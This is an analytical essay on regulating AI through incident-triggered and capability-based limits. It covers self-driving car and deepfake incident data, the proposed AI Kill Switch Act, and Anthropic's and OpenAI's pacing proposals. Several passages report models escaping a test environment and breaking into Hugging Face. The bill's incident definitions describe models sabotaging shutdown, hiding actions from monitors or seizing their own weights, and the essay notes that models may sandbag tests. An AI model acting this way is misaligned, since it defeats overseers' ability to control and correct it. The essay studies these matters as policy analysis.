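Part of this failure was inevitable because the news database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never occurs in the state's series. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or 33%, compared with roughly 21% expected by chance.

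The two sources also count different things, so some mismatch was likely even if both were accurate. A collision report may describe a scraped bumper, while the database covers incidents that journalists found newsworthy, including events outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human driver.

The suspension of Cruise in October 2023 shows a worse problem for feedback control. In the state's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavy coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the database did not show the large fall in Cruise's collisions. A rule based on the news count would have given no grounds for easing restrictions, and might have tightened them because of news coverage of an earlier restriction.

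Dividing the number of incidents by miles driven did not show whether the cars were becoming safer. The database had 39 incidents, and the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The team attributes the incidents to more driving rather than greater danger. But neither the count nor the rate had a trend distinguishable from zero, and some incidents happened outside California, where the mileage figures do not apply.

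### Experts in place of triggers

Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know a technology should declare its phase, using incident counts as one input, instead of letting counts trigger the declaration automatically. Their own classification gives some support for this. It puts any month with a steep enough three-month rise into "rapid expansion", and it put self-driving cars there in February 2025 based on about four incidents. The team forecast 0.8 incidents a month for the following months.

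The team has much less evidence that experts would do better. To show what an expert could learn from the news reports, they read those about California incidents that did not involve Teslas. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported collision in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, and that risk therefore depends mainly on how far the cars drive.

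That assumption rules out changes in underlying risk, which are what a regulator most needs to detect. If an update made every car more dangerous while the fleet stayed the same size, this kind of reading would miss the change. The team acknowledge that they found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

The test was also not blind, because the same team had analysed the state's data. Their statistical analysis of that data places shifts in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the dates they chose for Cruise. In a later conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues nevertheless write that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". A fairer test would give several outside experts only the news reports, have each declare phases separately, and then compare their answers with the state's records.

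The failed comparison is also stronger evidence against using news data than against using triggers. The same statistical method detected Cruise's suspension within three months when applied to the company's mandatory reports, which an automatic rule could use. Experts also add delay, and Austin's officials sometimes used their discretion to postpone both tightening and loosening restrictions.

### Deepfakes and tools that nobody can recall

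There is no official record of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) to check news reports against. Abraham's team collected 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for exposure, they used GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects, on eight popular deepfake programs. Their model predicted each month's incidents from this proxy, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curve for growth over time. They then looked for lasting shifts in the gap between actual and predicted incidents.

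The team found a break in March 2022. For the remaining 43 months, the gap averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean, and the team saw no return to the earlier state. Reported incidents rose from about 0.3 a month just before the break to 6.5 a month after it. The date is less certain than the rise, because the main break moved to September 2021 or February 2022 when the team varied its assumption about how quickly old programs fall out of use.

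Dividing the same data more finely complicates the claim that there was no recovery. From February to September 2025, reported incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest rate in the series, but the adjusted signal was back near its average. The team interpret this as a return to the old rate of incidents per available tool, and leave open whether the improvement is real.

That interpretation is doubtful because their own index runs only from 10 to 100. It can account for at most a tenfold increase, but incidents had risen 66-fold from 0.2 a month in the first period. Incidents per unit of the index therefore rose at least sixfold. The signal looked normal because the model already allowed for growth over time and greater search interest. A regulator relying on that signal might have lifted restrictions while recorded incidents were at their highest.

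The team also compared the signal in the three months before each of 22 measures against deepfakes with the signal in the three months after. The signal fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. The Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and the EU's AI Act had no detectable effect. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them.

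The figures for TikTok are weak support for this. At 0.3 incidents a month, three months contain about one incident. By the same method, the signal rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. The two effects are almost equal and opposite, and the contest is unlikely to have caused more fraud, which suggests that the method is picking up noise. August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, was also early to look for an effect, because most of the Act's obligations did not yet apply.

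Self-driving cars and deepfake programs differ in who controls them. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company stopped its tests, and regulators knew whom to contact. Deepfake programs were on GitHub, where users had copied them thousands of times. Deleting the original leaves every copy working on someone's own computer, where no provider can switch it off or record how often it is used. A regulator therefore can neither stop its use nor measure exposure, and often does not know which tool was involved in an incident. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer.

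Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made and hosted by xAI, were producing an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour, many of them of real women and minors. After a public outcry, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

Once people have copied a tool, limits have to apply to the services around it, such as social networks that spread the fakes it makes and cloud companies that rent out computing power. A regulator could still tighten and loosen those limits as the number of incidents changed. The limits would slow the spread of fakes, but they wouldn't stop someone from making one at home and sending it privately.

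### A narrower question

An analyst can begin with one kind of harm and look for any data that bear on it, instead of correcting a general count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) require a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Their main example is the number of conversations each year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

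Under this wording, each conversation counts as one incident, whether or not anyone is injured. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and classifies the change.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot show either direction, the answer is "unclassifiable". The team recommend abstaining when experts cannot agree, or when the highest plausible estimate is more than 100 times the lowest.

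For the chatbot question, they started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all chatbots, which they estimated had 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. To estimate harm, they inferred from OpenAI's tests of its own models that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

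| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

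The monitor's entries rose almost tenfold in a year, although these estimates suggest that each conversation became much less likely to go wrong over the same period. Mengesha and colleagues classify the change as "mitigating", a label that can apply even when there are 1.6 million more harmful conversations. It shows only whether the rate of harm is rising or falling, so a regulator would still have to decide whether four million harmful conversations are tolerable.

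### How sure the classification is

The team allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values from those ranges many times. This gave weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The weights are deliberately cautious. Harm per conversation decreases in about 82% of draws under the same assumptions, but the method shifts weight to "unclassifiable" when a substantial minority of draws show the opposite trend.

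The ranges are rough guesses, and they treat the harm and exposure estimates as independent. But the team calculated both from the same user numbers, so an error in those numbers cancels out of the harmful share. The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

Those tests used what OpenAI called "challenging" conversations, in which a model is presumably more likely to fail than in ordinary ones, so applying their failure rate to every conversation about self-harm probably makes the totals too high. The direction of the change would still be right if the improvement carried over to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots. Neither is certain, and AI companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

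Annual totals also don't show when the change happened. The team's inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025, by which time use had grown sevenfold. A regulator comparing the two years in January 2026 would have seen harm rise by two-thirds and might have tightened restrictions months after the models had improved. Monthly estimates would avoid this problem, but they would need usage figures and test results that companies publish only occasionally.

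The method works better where the law requires reports. Federally recorded crashes involving automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles, and the method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the mileage, which the team partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements.

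Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three other questions: data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and losses to deepfake investment scams. For scams and cyberattacks, exposure means the number of attempts, and nobody records the attempts that fail unnoticed.

A feedback rule would need to specify what happens to restrictions when the indicator is unusable. If restrictions stayed the same, a provider expecting tighter limits would gain by withholding its usage figures. Tightening them by default would give the provider a reason to publish those figures, but would be unfair when the provider doesn't have the missing figures either, as with deepfake scams.

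## The AI Kill Switch Act and its triggers

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their systems and to report certain incidents. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to act. The bill would cover general-purpose models, unlike California's robotaxi rules, which cover one product on public roads.

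The AI Kill Switch Act is not law. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A separate Senate bill would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. That bill stalled on 16 September, when Senator Rand Paul objected to fast-tracking it. He argued that its mandate was so broad that it might cover search engines and medical software, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.

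### Required steps and optional ones

The House bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

The bill has two lists of measures. Companies must be able to carry out all the measures on the first list, and an emergency order may include any of them. DHS only has to consider requiring the measures on the second list.

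| Measure | Required, and available in an emergency order | DHS must consider requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle the system by slowing it, limiting access or cutting its computing power | | Yes |
| Disable or restrict one capability | | Yes |
| Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use | Yes | |
| Suspend the whole system | | Yes |
| Cut off users' access | Yes | |
| Stop the model from producing output | Yes | |
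| Shut the system down | Yes | Yes |
| Move operations to a backup or an earlier version | | Yes |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the Act as creating a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The Act's text is weaker, because DHS could consider the gentler measures without requiring them. An emergency order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the wording allows for measures outside the first list. But DHS could hardly order a company to throttle a system if the company had never built a way to do so.

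In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The two lists also apply at different times. The graduated measures are meant for when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. The emergency power begins only once DHS has determined that an incident has happened, so DHS could not use it to order even the mildest step against a serious risk it learned of beforehand.

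A shutdown can do harm. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure, and compares them to a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips with built-in access for investigators. The comparison is loose, since the company would operate the switch and DHS would only order its use. Still, an intruder who gained control of the switch could cut off every hospital or power company that relied on the model. The draft tells DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and falling back to an earlier version of the model would limit the damage.

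### A single event as the trigger

Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident" if they happen outside testing:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
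- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the files that make up the model.

One such event is enough for an emergency order. DHS does not have to measure how often incidents occur or how fast they are increasing. This suits grave events that are too rare for a regulator to calculate a useful rate.

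It works much less well for common events, because only the second kind of incident has a minimum size. Suppose a service handles 100 million tasks a day and its model hides an action from its monitor once in every 10 million tasks, which makes ten covered incidents a day. If the next version hides actions a tenth as often, there is still one covered incident a day, so the emergency power remains available. DHS would make the limits as strict as it considered proportionate.

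DHS would also have to decide when to lift an order, because the draft sets no condition or date for ending one. Report 9's lockdowns ended when the weekly count fell to a set level, but DHS would have no such count to track after an order triggered by a single event. California's regulator has the same difficulty with Waymo's freeway ban, though Waymo can apply to have it lifted.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company can only appeal the order itself. It has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The request fails if DHS doesn't reply within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. All these deadlines run from the first days of the order, so a company that needed four months to repair its model would have no formal procedure for showing that the repair had worked.

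### Whether the July incident would count

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they introduced the bill two days later, but the draft is dated 13 July, before the breach became public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

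The bill probably would not have covered this incident. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concluded that the event might not qualify for a shutdown order.

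The exclusion for testing arguably did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and models that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers whose owners did not agree to the test.

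Another obstacle is that at least one of the models was unreleased. The bill covers a company if it offers the technology to others and earned enough from it in the previous year. An unreleased model meets neither condition if each model counts as a separate technology. Under that reading, even a model released in February would not be covered until the following January, and its developer might have replaced it by then. The gap disappears if the whole product line counts as one technology, and DHS could choose that reading because it would update the definitions every year.

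Excluding tests is useful because companies look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they would look less hard if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. But the exclusion could also cover the kind of event Lieu has used to argue for the bill. In August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests.

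Lieu said in the same interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

### Reporting deadlines and the time to notice

A company would have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. Other laws set similar or shorter deadlines. The periods given here are from the texts as adopted, and later amendments may have changed them.

The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models, sets the same three deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Two state laws cover the most advanced models. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death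 or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

Start dates are more likely to have changed. California's law applied from January 2026, and New York's was due to apply from January 2027. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

A 15-day reporting deadline would be too slow for the continuous steering that Casella studied, which requires a total delay of less than 0.225 times the doubling time. Even if a regulator reacted the instant a report arrived, incidents would have to take at least 67 days to double for this steering to work. With a 72-hour deadline, the minimum doubling time would be about 13 days.

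In all these laws, however, the reporting deadline runs only from when the company learns of the incident. According to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the July breach drew attention. If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident and 15 to report it, the regulator hears about it after 75 days. Cutting the deadline to three days would reduce that only to 63 days, while better monitoring could save far more time.

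Without waiting for a company's report, DHS could investigate, demand documents and act on what a victim or journalist had found. The bill sets no deadline for deciding whether an incident has occurred, so that step could add days or months of delay.

### Incidents that the rules miss

Prompt reporting does not help if an event doesn't count as an incident under the rules. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three required no response. The team then used the difficult cases to look for weaknesses in the law as of April 2026.

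The first weakness is waiting for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief does with the model. By the time the harm is confirmed, it may be too late to prevent more. International health rules require a country to report any case of smallpox at once. Gomez's team recommend the same rule for stolen weights, help with chemical or biological weapons, and a developer's loss of control over its model.

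In one test case, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Criminals could have used the same opening, but little harm followed, so a rule based on harm would not cover the episode. Under the team's criteria, it was a near miss that deserved an alert.

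The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this weakness, because three of its four kinds of incident require no injury or damage. It does less to avoid the second weakness, judging each incident alone. If the same chatbot flaw contributed to one death in each of ten cities over a year, the draft does not make clear whether those deaths would together meet the ten-death threshold for a covered incident. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues would do the same for AI.

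Thresholds can also be too vague or too high to use. The AI Act counts breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether one has occurred. SB 53 sets clear thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, but these leave out a great deal of harm. The Kill Switch Act's figures are much lower, but its fourth kind of incident is too vague, since engineers may disagree about whether a model was pursuing an unintended goal or just made a mistake.

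The last weakness matters most for limits based on rates. All of these laws are designed around separate events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI's figures imply that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental distress, and no single conversation marks the start of the problem. A trigger based on the presence of such users would never switch off, but without one the law would not cover them.

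Gomez's team propose acting on a change in the rate instead, as financial firms do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set a tolerance. The measurements and tolerance would be close to the indicator and trigger of a lockdown scheme. But setting a tolerance relative to current levels means accepting those levels. If the baseline is 500,000 distressed users a week, a rule triggered by a 20% rise would not take effect until there were 600,000.

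Ten cases chosen by the team that wrote the criteria cannot show how often real incidents go unreported. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. But their reading of what the laws leave out does not depend on the number of cases.

### The incentive to under-report

A company that reports an incident gives the government grounds to restrict its product. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs of an incident, but have the least reason to report them. Outsiders may see the harm without knowing what caused it. California's regulators faced this problem in their dispute with Cruise over video of a crash.

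A company can keep its count low without lying. It could class an event as part of a test, or decide that the model's behaviour was within what its developers intended. It could also monitor less closely. The 15 days run from when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can overlook them without breaching the deadline. The most careful company would then report the most incidents and might face the tightest limits.

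Penalties are meant to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the business. A product that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, more than the $20 million maximum fine. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

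Late reporting is cheaper still. If an honest report from that company led to a ten-day shutdown, the company would lose $270 million in revenue. Hiding the incident for 100 days would risk a fine of at most $200 million, or an expected fine of $40 million if the chance of discovery were one in five. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of being caught, and the bill directs DHS to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine. Even so, raising the chance of discovery may do more to encourage prompt reporting than raising the fine.

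### Audits and other sources of reports

Audits are the most direct way to raise that chance. Suppose a service causes three incidents per million tasks and its provider reports half of them. An auditor who checked two million random tasks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unreported incident. This assumes the logs are complete and the auditor can recognise an incident, which is easier for a deleted database than for bad medical advice.

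Under the Kill Switch Act's audit provisions, DHS must verify that a company has carried out an emergency order. The bill does not require regular checks on whether companies report all their incidents, though DHS could use its general powers to investigate. A second bipartisan House bill would require security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Those audits might find weak controls without counting past incidents. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, has called for mandatory reporting combined with the power to investigate serious incidents, because voluntary reports have proved insufficient.

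Employees often know about an incident before any auditor does, but the Kill Switch Act does not protect those who report one against their employer's wishes. Under the Act, the non-public information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom of information laws. The exemption may make companies more willing to share details, but it prevents outside researchers from comparing the official reports with other evidence.

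Aviation encourages reports in another way, by investigating near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues point out that international rules require this. A feedback rule cannot fully copy this approach, because a report that can trigger a restriction works against the company's interests even if nobody assigns blame. A regulator could collect reports of near misses without using them to set limits, and base the limits on events that are harder to hide, such as deaths or break-ins at other companies.

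Victims can report those events themselves. In July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. If DHS had relied on OpenAI alone, it would have learned of the intrusion later. But Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect and investigate an attack on its servers, while a person who has received harmful advice from a chatbot may never realise it was harmful.

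## Developers' limits based on capability

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would follow an incident. A developer using a capability trigger can act earlier, because it tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work before anyone outside the company uses the model. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced several limits of roughly this kind for itself, and OpenAI proposed a set for all leading developers.

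### A toolkit from 2023

The idea of graduated limits on a released model is older. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued that testing before release would miss some dangers. Testers cannot try every use, and users later make a model more capable by connecting it to new tools. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave as the testers want. The three researchers therefore argued that developers should be ready to restrict a released model after an incident or when they discover a dangerous ability.

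The paper lists five restrictions: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning some applications, and shutting the model down. A developer could combine them to suit the danger, so they do not form a fixed scale like Austin's stages. Some could take effect automatically where a failure would spread too fast for people to meet and decide. The paper leaves each developer to set its own thresholds.

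One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows how a restriction might begin and end. A company raises the number of prompts that users may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the lower limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts this restriction some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking. The model never changed, so testing it before release could easily have missed the danger.

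O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdowns to become harder as more customers came to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when few businesses had built anything on them. Their proposal covers only hosted models.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the same restrictions as one layer of a broader defence. Developers were slower to adopt them. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. The Kill Switch Act's lists of measures now cover much of the 2023 toolkit, while Anthropic's recent limits apply mostly before release.

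### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They concern frontier models, the most capable ones. Misuse classifiers are programs that check a model's conversations for dangerous requests or answers. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text.

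| Measure | Trigger | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Anthropic found its misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models need | The classifiers improve enough |
| Pretraining of the next model delayed from November to January | Anthropic decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had | At least six weeks pass, and Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
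| No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment | Anthropic has a new frontier model | 14 days pass |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The table contains no incident counts. Amodei writes that no safety or security incident caused the training delay. The limits on release and pretraining apply when the safeguards are too weak for what a model can do, so Anthropic can end them by improving the safeguards.

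A suspended service produces no useful incident count, but a company can test a classifier against prepared attacks while the model is off the market. Such tests can still mislead. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into closed lanes again after a software update that was supposed to prevent this.

A more serious weakness is that Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. One reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work,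 which is some evidence of a real sacrifice.

The 14-day wait needs less judgement because it ends on a set date, like the lockdowns in the weekly schedule that Bin's team simulated. It is meant to slow a loop in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. Someone would still have to decide which models are a big enough advance to require a wait.

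### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
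| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to most white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait by law | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to most white-collar work |

The training delay has little effect in this model because Anthropic's research continues during it. The wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model. The legal version assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All the figures are medians of wide ranges, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

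However, Amodei wanted the delay mainly to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and two or three days is a poor measure of how well it serves that purpose. Six weeks of security work before the weights exist could be valuable even if the next model arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposed measure was perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026)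 that developers should use it to compare their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing each time among ten equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is ln 10, or about 2.3.

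Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The trigger is a model about to pass a limit, and the condition for lifting the restriction is progress in monitoring. Unlike lockdown levels, the limits would normally move only towards more capable models.

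Loss has advantages as an indicator. A developer knows it at the end of pretraining, long before any customer uses the model. It has also stayed informative while many tests of AI ability have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

But a loss limit may leave little time to prepare. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the old pace, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the loss of today's best model. At the new pace, they would take about four months. Only if companies actually stop at fixed limits are those limits safer than incident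 counts in this respect, since a late milestone then delays the next model rather than the response to harm.

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A limit based on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the same. Lorica reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

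If the limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit rose.

Developers might also game a limit on loss, for example by leaving the kind of text used for the measurement out of pretraining and teaching the same skills later. The raw model would predict that text badly and so stay within the limit. Using several measurements, as Pachocki proposes, would make this harder.

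### The case for acting before an incident

Feedback control can act only after incidents occur. Report 9 projected 13,000 deaths even with its lockdown rule working as designed. Such a rule makes sense when the early cases do little harm compared with the harm it prevents. With an engineered pandemic, or a model that nobody can shut down, the first incident could cause most of the harm, and even a rule triggered by a single incident would not prevent that one.

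A good safety record would not be very reassuring either. If a model created a 1% chance each year of a disaster that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but the incident count would probably still be zero after a decade.

Some irreversible events do no immediate damage. The theft of a model's weights, for example, may hurt nobody on the day it happens, but from then on, no restriction the developer places on its own service will affect the stolen copy. The only reliable time to improve security is before the theft, which is a good argument for Amodei's decision to delay training until the weights are better protected.

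Rapid progress strengthens the case for limits based on capability. If each generation of models can do things the last could not, several years of incident data will cover systems that companies have already replaced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded these measures, Amodei argued that capabilities must advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go furthest, proposing an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

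A regulator may get some warning from near misses. Developers learned from the break-ins by models under test in the summer of 2026, and the harm was bearable. But a catastrophe may come without a near miss first, or people may not recognise the near miss as one.

### The case against

A capability trigger can miss the most dangerous model and restrict a harmless one, because it depends on tests. A model that detects a test can perform below its real ability and so avoid setting off the trigger. The developer also has little reason to look hard for an ability that would delay its own product. Even a test run in good faith covers only the tools and prompts that the testers tried.

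Developers can't easily tell when a capability threshold is too strict. When a developer withholds a model, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, so a threshold that is far too strict produces the same record of no incidents as a correct one. An incident count at least shows when a service has been running without trouble. Capability limits offer no similar way to correct a mistake, and each new model is likely to exceed a fixed threshold by more than the last.

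A model that can do harm will not necessarily do it. The skills that let a model break into a network also let it find weaknesses for the network's owner to repair. Limits based on capability can therefore delay benefits. Amodei, who favours limits, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by two months would mean about 17,000 more deaths.

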